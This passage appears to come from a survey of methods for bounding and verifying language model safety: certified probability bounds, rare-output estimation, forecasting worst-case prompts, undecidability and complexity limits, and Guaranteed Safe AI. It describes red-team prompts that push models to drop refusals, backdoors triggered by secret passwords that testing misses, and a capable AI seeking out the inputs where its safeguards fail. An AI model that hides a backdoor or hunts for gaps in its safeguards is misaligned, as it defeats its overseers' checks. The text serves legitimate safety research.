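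The user also sets a *tolerance*, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved end is more probable than that. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would stop at the end of the table. A response is never more probable than its beginning, so any method that builds such a tree has to run the model on every unfinished response above the tolerance. BEAVER runs it only on those, and Wadhwa and colleagues use this to prove that no such method needs fewer runs.

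A modern model has around 150,000 tokens to choose from, too many to track at every step. BEAVER tracks at most the 500 most likely and treats the probability of the others as unresolved. The bounds are still correct, though they may be wider as a result.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model completed a list of names and email addresses, and giving an address from a leaked collection counted as a violation. In the secure-code task, it continued a C or C++ program cut off just before an insecure line, and fixed rules judged the result. In the toxicity task, it finished a sentence, and the classifier Detoxify scored the result. The researchers began every request with instructions that pushed the model toward harmful output, such as telling it never to refuse. They limited responses to 16 tokens for the privacy task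 and 32 for the other two.

They call a prompt *risky* if BEAVER proves that the probability of an acceptable response is below 90%, *safe* if BEAVER proves that it is at least 90%, and *open* if the bounds don't settle the question. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts out of 300 for each task:

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
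| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for secure code and toxicity, and 3.5 seconds for privacy, where a few likely addresses account for most of the probability. Running 32 prompts at a time, it finished all 300 prompts for a task in under 25 minutes, using one graphics processor, or two for the largest model. These results are sound for models far larger than any in the verification competition, but each result covers only a single prompt instead of a whole region of inputs.

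"Safe" is a weak label here, because a prompt labeled safe can still lead to a violation up to 10% of the time. Much stricter thresholds are not achievable on these tasks. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, an average of 39% of the probability was unresolved at a tolerance of 0.01, 25% at 0.001 and 15% at 0.0001. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about five times as many runs of the model. If this trend continued, bringing the unresolved share below one in a million would take about 25 more tenfold cuts.

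The 300 prompts for each task are a random sample from a collection of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of requests and hostile instructions, so the researchers could also bound the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and 27% of the secure-code prompts are risky for every model. For toxicity, the same minimum ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because every prompt in the collections is an attempt to make the model misbehave.

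The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same limit on runs, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for secure code. The random verifier did badly partly because repeated responses add nothing to its total. Ordinary statistics would have done much better. The limit of 2,500 runs allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if 60 of them were toxic, a developer could be practically certain that the true rate was above 10%.

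BEAVER's result doesn't depend on random sampling, and anyone with the weights can check it, but repeating the calculation can give a slightly different answer. When the researchers ran the same test twice on Qwen3-4B, 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category because the software computed slightly different token probabilities each time.

The main results also cover only a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. Many products use narrower sampling settings, which make verification easier. For Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, only 9 secure-code prompts remained undecided, compared with 144 in the same test without these restrictions. Almost all the newly decided prompts were safe, and the number of risky ones went from 103 to 102.

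### Proofs of harm without proofs of safety

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree of responses, but only for harmful ones. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt, average the model's internal numbers for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction that should point towards harm. Their method explores the branches that best combine high probability with internal numbers that point in this direction. Each time the oracle flags a response, it adds the response's exact probability to a running total.

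This total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the direction is useless, because a poor direction only makes the search miss harmful responses. In one experiment, the researchers asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle flagged any response that named one of three acids. They limited each method to 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen full responses. None of the sampled responses was harmful, which showed only that the rate was probably below 26%. Within the same limit, the search found harmful responses whose probabilities added up to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a temperature of 1, and as little as 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at a lower temperature.

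A lower bound that small shows that harmful output is possible, but it has little practical meaning by itself. If the probability were exactly 4 × 10⁻³⁴, a model answering a billion requests a day since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly not have produced a single harmful response. The true probability could be far higher, though.

BEAVER can also prove that a model is likely to produce harmful output, because everything its oracle rejects adds to the proven probability of a violation. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri's method and compared it with BEAVER on two models, using 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, Nazeri's method certified 6 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER, because its developers chose to test whether the probability of a violation exceeds 10%,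 and Nazeri's method is meant for much rarer violations.

Long responses are a problem for both methods. If the model gives each token of a typical answer a probability of 0.8, a 32-token answer has a probability of about 0.0008, which is below the tolerance of 0.001 that BEAVER used for code and toxicity. For a 300-token answer, the probability is about 10⁻²⁹. At that length, almost everything the model might write would stay unresolved.

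Safety is harder to prove than harm partly because a toxic sentence makes a response toxic however it continues, so the oracle can reject all the continuations at once. It can't accept all the continuations of an acceptable beginning in the same way, because some may turn toxic. Even refusals are hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On the toxicity task, 301 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's chains contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the safety of only one of the answers that followed, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways that the probability of each wording falls below the tolerance.

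Limiting the length of responses makes the calculation manageable but leaves out anything the model writes past the limit. If a response is harmless for 32 tokens and turns insulting at the 33rd, BEAVER counts it as acceptable. The bounds also cover only the tested prompts and only what the oracle flags.

### Estimating rare outputs without proof

Researchers who want to cover rarer events or more prompts usually settle for estimates. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has looked for arguments that are weaker than proofs but still use knowledge of how a model works. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls these *heuristic arguments*. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes that quantities are independent until given a reason to think they are related.

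For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one prompt in 10,000. If we presume the conditions are independent, we can estimate that the model answers harmfully once in 100 million prompts, even if nobody has ever seen both hold at once. New information can overturn this estimate, unlike a valid proof. If someone shows that the same unusual word triggers both conditions, the estimate rises to as much as one in 10,000.

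Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that turns such arguments into estimates, but they leave open whether any algorithm can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. In the example, a developer who mentions the two conditions but not the shared word would get an estimate 10,000 times too low.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens that a model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, but they limited each estimation method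 to 65,536 runs.

One method takes the model's internal numbers just before the final layer and splits them into two parts that are uncorrelated across samples. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines each first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

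The alternative is *importance sampling*, which draws from an altered distribution q in which the event is more common and corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} \, \mathbf{1}[\text{the event happens for } x_i]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose an event happens once in a million draws from p but once in ten draws from q, and every input that causes it is 100,000 times as likely under q. Then 1,000 draws from q should contain about 100 such inputs. Each has a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, or one in a million.

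Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. If a model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a long secret password, the search would probably never find it, and the estimate would be zero. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use the model's internal numbers because these might work even when no search can find an example.

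Estimates of zero also made the methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton's main measure of error depends on the true probability divided by the estimate, so it is undefined when the estimate is zero. They therefore used the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that this correction requires the probabilities the methods are supposed to estimate. It proposes a different measure and an estimator that approaches a rare event in stages. For instance, a probability of one in a billion can be the product of nine stages that each have a probability of one in ten, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each stage.

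### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment would be. They started with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A few prompts usually account for most of the risk. They fit a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

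The curve assumes that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is two thirds of its earlier size. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have produced no harmful output.

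The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword, as a stand-in for useful instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

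The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method also assumes the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones didn't learn from their failures.

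### How far to trust the newest estimates

Newer methods apply importance sampling to a model's responses instead of its prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Rico Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal numbers as it runs so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and reweight the results to estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers. With 500 responses, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They report that ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples to match their estimates.

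*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model. The retraining rewards the copy for producing the event and penalizes it for drifting too far from the original. This method needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to the event, whereas Angell's needs examples of harmful responses to start from, which can be hard to obtain when harm is rare.

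The researchers tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the copy. On GPT-2 small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such rare events typically fell within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value. If the true probability were 10⁻⁸, most estimates would lie between about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

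That is impressive for such rare events, but Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Nobody has independently established the chance that a large deployed model will help with a weapon. The retrained copy may also learn to produce only the kinds of harmful response that are easiest to find. If 99% of the original model's chance of giving a harmful response comes from responses that the copy almost never gives, the estimate will usually be about 100 times too low, as will most repeat estimates made with the same copy.

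Overestimates are easier to limit. If researchers fix the altered model before they draw the samples, the average of an importance-sampling estimate over many repetitions can't exceed the true probability. Because the estimate also can't be negative, it is more than 20 times too high at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in a million therefore shows with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least one in 20 million, but it gives no comparable upper bound. A developer can reasonably delay a release because of a high estimate, but a low one justifies a release only if there are other reasons to think that the search didn't miss much.

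## Which limits on verification have been proven?

Better algorithms and faster computers will make some proofs about networks easier. Other obstacles are likely to remain whatever tools people build, and they come in three kinds:

- A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs.
- A question is *intractable* if algorithms can answer it in every case, but every known one can take exponential time or longer.
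- A claim is *unobservable* if no finite number of tests can establish it, because it covers an unlimited number of inputs.

A chatbot with a fixed maximum prompt length raises no undecidable questions, but verifying it may still be intractable.

### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to other properties of programs' behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

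No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain forbidden word. If one could, we could use it to find out whether a program M stops on an input w. We would write a new program that runs M on w without printing anything and then prints the forbidden word. The new program prints the word if and only if M stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

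Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. A sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible, and people can still prove particular programs correct, as Turing did for his factorial program. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting the states in a machine's description.

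The theorem applies to *Turing-complete* systems, which can run any program if they have enough time and memory. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is Turing-complete if its memory can grow without limit. The theorem doesn't apply to a single network with a fixed context length (the largest number of tokens it can take in at once), because the network stops after a limited number of calculations and can receive only finitely many prompts. In principle, a verifier could settle any question about the network's behaviour by running it on every possible prompt.

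In practice, no computer could check every prompt. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ prompts every second since the beginning of the universe would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵. A useful verifier therefore has to prove results about enormous numbers of prompts at once, which can be intractable.

### Logic puzzles inside networks

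*Reluplex* proves the best-known result of this kind, that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. *NP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding a solution is hard. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists, but nobody has proven this.

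The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)", where each letter is true (1) or false (0). The network computes "not a" as 1 − a. For each bracket, it adds up the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ and calculates

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The result for each bracket is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. If a is true and b and c are false, both brackets give 1 and the total is 2. If a and b are true and c is false, the second bracket gives 0 and the total is 1. The output can therefore reach 2 exactly when some assignment of true or false to the letters makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists for formulas of any length is an NP-complete problem.

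Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which is a problem because setting every letter to 0.5 gives each bracket a sum of 1.5 and a result of 1, whatever the formula is. *Reluplex* adds the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and requires it to lie between 0 and ε. This is meant to keep each input x close to 0 or 1, but the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is still allowed. An easy way to repair the proof is to require x − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) to equal 0 instead. For inputs between 0 and 1, this happens only at 0 and 1.

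Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, then in any proof system some networks that meet their specifications have no short proof that they do.

These results describe the hardest networks, which may be very different from the ones people use. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for example, were not trained to encode logic puzzles, and three verifiers settled every ACAS Xu instance in the 2026 competition.

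### Transformers with inputs of any length

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a much stronger result for transformers, but only for an idealized version that uses *unique-hard attention*. Each head copies information from the single position with the highest score, instead of taking a weighted average over all positions. If several positions tie, it takes the leftmost or the rightmost one. The transformer reads an input of any length and answers yes or no. If "yes" means that something forbidden has happened, a verifier has to find out whether any input leads to a yes.

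This problem is provably *EXPSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the transformer. It follows from established theorems, without any unproven assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Checking whether two such transformers give the same answers on all inputs is equally hard.

The proof relies on the fact that a small transformer can check a very long calculation. Suppose the input lists the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a marker after each. At every marker, an attention head can attend to the previous marker, and the transformer can check that the number has gone up by one. The transformer grows only modestly with the number of digits n, but the shortest input it accepts contains 2ⁿ numbers.

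Bergsträßer and colleagues then use these numbers as addresses for the memory cells of a simulated computer. The input contains a full copy of the memory after every step the computer takes. To check a cell, a head retrieves the cell's contents from one step earlier by finding the most recent occurrence of the same address. The simulated computer has at least 2ⁿ cells, enough to count up to 2^(2ⁿ) before it stops, so the shortest input that gets a yes has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

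Deployed language models differ from these idealized transformers in several ways, including their use of softmax attention. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) describes an intermediate type, average-hard attention, which averages the values of tied positions and can be treated as a special case of soft attention. The idealized transformers also have no position information except whether one token comes before or after another. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the question of how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe such calculations to future work. They cite a weaker hardness result by Sälzer and colleagues for fixed-precision transformers that mix soft and hard attention. Sälzer and colleagues also found that verification becomes undecidable for softmax transformers if their numbers can have any finite number of digits.

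The most important difference is the length of the input, since no deployed model can read 10³⁰⁸ tokens. If prompts have at most 1,000 tokens, a single run of the model is enough to check a proposed counterexample about its next token, so the search for one is in NP. Some cases can still be very hard, but the EXPSPACE result no longer applies.

### What tests can't settle

Another limit applies to testers who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a system that passes all of them but is catastrophically unsafe on some other input. The proof takes a system that behaves well on the tested inputs and adds a backdoor that an untested input triggers.

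The trigger for a backdoor could be a secret password of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such passwords, so a billion random guesses would almost certainly miss it. This limit applies to what a tester can observe by running the network. Reading the weights might still reveal the trigger, and a proof about the weights could in principle rule out a backdoor.

### Claims that safe general AI is impossible

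Several researchers go further and argue that safe general AI is mathematically impossible. Their papers appeared as preprints, whereas *Reluplex* passed peer review for a conference and Bergsträßer and colleagues thank anonymous reviewers in their paper. Each of these researchers also defines safety differently, and their conclusions depend heavily on the definitions.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They define an AGI as a system that has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

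To see why, suppose people use the system to find out which programs always stop. Someone writes a program that asks the system about the program itself. If the system answers that the program stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe system can't answer that the program stops, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes the system is safe can prove this in a few lines, but the system can never give that answer.

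Developers could train a new version that answers correctly about this program, but then someone could write a similar program about the new version. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a finite form of the theorem. For any time limit T, there is a question that a safe, trusted system can't answer in much less than T steps, although a human can prove the answer in a few lines. In another version of the theorem, the system states probabilities that may be off by up to 25 percentage points, and it still has to abstain on a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

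The theorem follows from its definitions, but those definitions have little to do with harm. Under them, a system would count as safe even if it correctly explained how to make nerve gas to anyone who asked. It also wouldn't count as an AGI if it solved every problem in medicine and engineering but answered "don't know" about this one program. Humans have the same weakness. If a program runs forever whenever Alice says that it stops, Alice can't correctly say that it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that practical definitions of safety and trust might avoid the conflict, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

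Gumbau Mezquita's definition is much broader, since a safety property can be any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that decides safety for every program. He adds that limiting the hardware doesn't help. An algorithm can check any one finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds in all finite systems. He concludes from such results that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, and presents this as a sharper form of a trade-off that Agarwal (2026) identified for sample-based certificates.

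He also applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. He proves, under some further conditions, that if a rewrite can make a safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite will change its safety status. He concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will remain so, but his own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it stops on every input, and the rewrite makes it run forever on every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. The question is undecidable for some other definitions of safety and some other rewrites, but that doesn't follow from his theorem.

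Gumbau Mezquita concludes more broadly that only narrow AI can have a lasting safety certificate, but a Turing-complete system that rewrites itself forever can have one too if its output is restricted. If a fixed gate lets out only the words "yes" and "no", the system provably never prints a bomb recipe. The theorem doesn't cover this system, because no rewrite can make it unsafe in that sense. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably regards such containment as a sacrifice of generality, but that doesn't make a lasting certificate impossible.

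Yao counts a system as perfectly safe only if it causes no harm on any input. When inputs have m bits, Yao proves that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete, using a system that acts safely exactly when a logical formula is true. The result still holds if developers tolerate harm on a share of inputs smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, because a single harmful input makes the share 2⁻ᵐ and so even one is too many.

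The theorem poses no practical obstacle to verifying a target such as one failure in a billion, although Yao claims that it makes such a target unverifiable for any sufficiently complex system. With 30 or more input bits, 2⁻ᵐ is smaller than one in a billion, so the target lies outside the range that the theorem covers. With 29 or fewer, there are at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can check them all.

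Another of Yao's theorems states that safe networks have *measure zero*, meaning that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being safe. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin, the distance from any input to the nearest point where its behaviour changes, varies continuously with the weights. This assumption contradicts the theorem if any network exceeds the required margin. For example, if the required margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.2, all networks with nearly the same weights also have margins above 0.1, so the safe networks fill a region with positive volume. Yao's experiment fits this better than the theorem, since 0.372% of 50,000 random policies had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao's arguments that training can't find a safe system, and can't learn safety from finite data, both rely on safe systems having measure zero.

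*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) defines a "catastrophe" as an abrupt change in a network's output after a small change in its input. Yao argues that networks able to approximate any continuous function must be full of catastrophes to be useful. Even if Yao is right, such networks aren't necessarily dangerous, because safety sometimes requires an abrupt change in the answer, as with the two questions about bleach. A type of network that can approximate any continuous function can also approximate very stable ones, so its flexibility doesn't determine how a particular trained network behaves.

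### Systems designed to be verified

The undecidability and complexity theorems concern verifiers that must work for every system of a given type, including systems that someone has made as hard to verify as possible. Engineers only need to verify the system they deploy, and they can choose a design that is easy to verify.

Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI than for ordinary software, because a capable system with the wrong goals will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want proofs that cover every input to a system, but such a proof doesn't require a method that can verify every system anyone could build. For example, the proof that the small two-input network never gives a negative output covers all its inputs with only two cases, however hard other networks are to verify.

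In 2025, Melo and colleagues argued for building guarantees in from the start by restricting advanced AI to finite systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this makes safety decidable for any one system, but objects that a system that modifies itself needs a guarantee for every version it might become. Developers could avoid that problem by verifying each new version before running it.

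But halting isn't enough, because a program can print a bomb recipe and then halt. And a finite system can have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, too many to check one by one, so its design also has to make the proof short. Even small design choices can affect how hard verification is. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that if every head in their idealized transformers looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties to the left, verification is in NEXP, a complexity class that is probably easier than EXPSPACE. If ties go to the right, the full difficulty remains. They suggest looking for other types of transformer that can't encode large counters.

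An AI system could also supply a proof with each new version of itself, and a simple, well-tested program could reject any version that comes without a valid proof. Checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one, and Lean can check proofs it could never have found. The checker therefore wouldn't need to be a general AI, although Gumbau Mezquita argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that people would then have to verify the supervisor as well.

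All these restrictions reduce what a system can do. A system with a time limit can't solve problems that take longer. A generous limit avoids most of that loss but does little to shorten the proof. A system that can run only code with a proof of safety can't run useful programs that nobody has proved safe, and one that can only answer yes or no can't write software at all. The image classifiers trained to be verifiable lost a good deal of accuracy. Nobody has built a highly capable language model in this way, so we don't know how much capability it would lose.

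## Can harm be specified, and can the system around a model be proven safe?

Even a system designed for easy verification needs a specification. The specification people want most is that an AI system causes no harm, but it is also the hardest to write. Some researchers propose writing it by modelling the parts of the world the system affects. Others leave harm undefined and prove narrower facts about the machines and software around a model.

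### Why harm is hard to define

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction for a treatment. As far as anyone knows at the time, this help is harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes useful for causing disease as well as treating it. Nobody could have found this danger by studying the system's answer, whether the pathogen already existed unnoticed or did not exist yet.

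Negligence law handles such cases by judging an action on what people could have known in advance. Großmann wants to judge AI systems the same way, because otherwise people could call any system misaligned after something went wrong. This is a fair way to assign blame, but it weakens the guarantee. A proof that an answer causes no foreseeable harm wouldn't cover the new pathogen, and the specification would still have to state everything people could foresee.

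Harm also depends on what the reader does with the information. "The lock on the museum's back door is broken" can help a locksmith repair the lock or a burglar get in, so a specification that forbids the sentence to stop the burglar also withholds it from the locksmith.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. Großmann cites researchers who in 2016 removed gender stereotypes from a computer's representations of words. They cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which links are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning. Such judgements change over time, and AI systems may help change them, for instance by getting people used to machines that act on their own.

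In 2025, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed using principles that come from a fair process, so that nobody has to find the correct values first. Großmann rightly objects that someone then has to define a fair process, but that may be an easier problem than finding the correct values, since societies already use votes and courts to settle rules that people disagree about. However, votes and courts produce rules in ordinary language, which would have to be turned into formulas before a verifier could use them.

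### Proofs about text and proofs about consequences

Whether a response contains a listed email address depends only on the response, y. Whether it causes harm also depends on the state of the world, w, and on what the reader does, u. Without any further information, proving that y is harmless would mean proving that

$$\text{no harm follows from } (y, w, u) \text{ for every } w \text{ and every } u$$

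Almost no response passes this test. A bread recipe can hurt a reader with a wheat allergy. Even a refusal can fail, because someone who gets no answer about mixing bleach and ammonia may go ahead and mix them. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit w and u to plausible cases, and someone has to decide which cases are plausible.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world. A weaker rule would forbid only advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. But checking this requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody fully understands the network.

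Developers can also use a measurable substitute for harm, as the oracles in probability bounds do. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can stop tracking harm once a system optimizes for them. For example, if a medical chatbot's developers measured harm by counting complaints, they could end up with a chatbot that talks patients out of complaining.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a specification, a verifier and a *world model*. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification can then define which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks whether the system meets the specification within that world model.

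Suppose an AI system controls the pump of a storm-water tank and tries to save electricity. In the world model, rain raises the water by 0 to 3 cm an hour. The pump takes an hour to start and then removes 4 cm an hour. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 cm.

With the water at 90 cm, the system proposes to leave the pump off for two hours and then start it. In the worst case, the water reaches 96 cm after two hours and 99 cm while the pump is starting, then falls by 1 cm an hour. The verifier approves the plan. It would reject a plan to wait three hours, because the water could then reach 102 cm.

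The verifier checks the plan, not the network that produced it, so the size limits on verifying networks don't apply. The proof would be the same few lines of arithmetic even if the plan came from the largest language model. The difficulty is instead in getting the world model and the specification right. This specification, for example, doesn't mention the street that the pump empties into, so the verifier would approve a plan that flooded it.

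Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked; 4: models proven to agree with the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
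| Safety specification | 0: none | 2: rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets; 4: a logical formula that uses some learned concepts; 6: hand-written formulas for broad safety properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 4: automated red-teaming; 8: a search that reports how much it has covered; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

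They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for the verifier. A filter trained from written rules and tested by human red-teamers would reach about level 2 for its specification and level 1 (ad hoc testing) for its verifier. Proofs about text alone can reach the highest level for the world model, since no fact about the world affects whether a response contains a certain word. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another, because even a perfect proof is only as reliable as the world model it is based on.

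The model can include uncertainty. In the tank example, the rain can take any value in its range, and the plan has to work for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, by listing the ways they might behave and checking the plan against each one. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

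$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 0.1% per hour, this is 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. Approving plans for short periods therefore helps a great deal, but ε is itself an unproven estimate.

A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. This doesn't always work. If 5 cm of rain fell in the first hour, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong and start the pump with the water at 95 cm. If the rain continued at that rate, the water would reach 100 cm while the pump was starting and overflow an hour later, because the pump can remove only 4 cm an hour.

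Water tanks and vehicles are among the easier applications Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. They also describe a medical agent with a model of the human body, a "climate agent" that proposes ways to stabilize the climate without damaging ecosystems, and an agent that approves a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful uses is provably below a set limit.

### The claim that proof is the only path

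Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that only proof can guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do what is provably impossible. Because proofs are easy to check, people wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote them.

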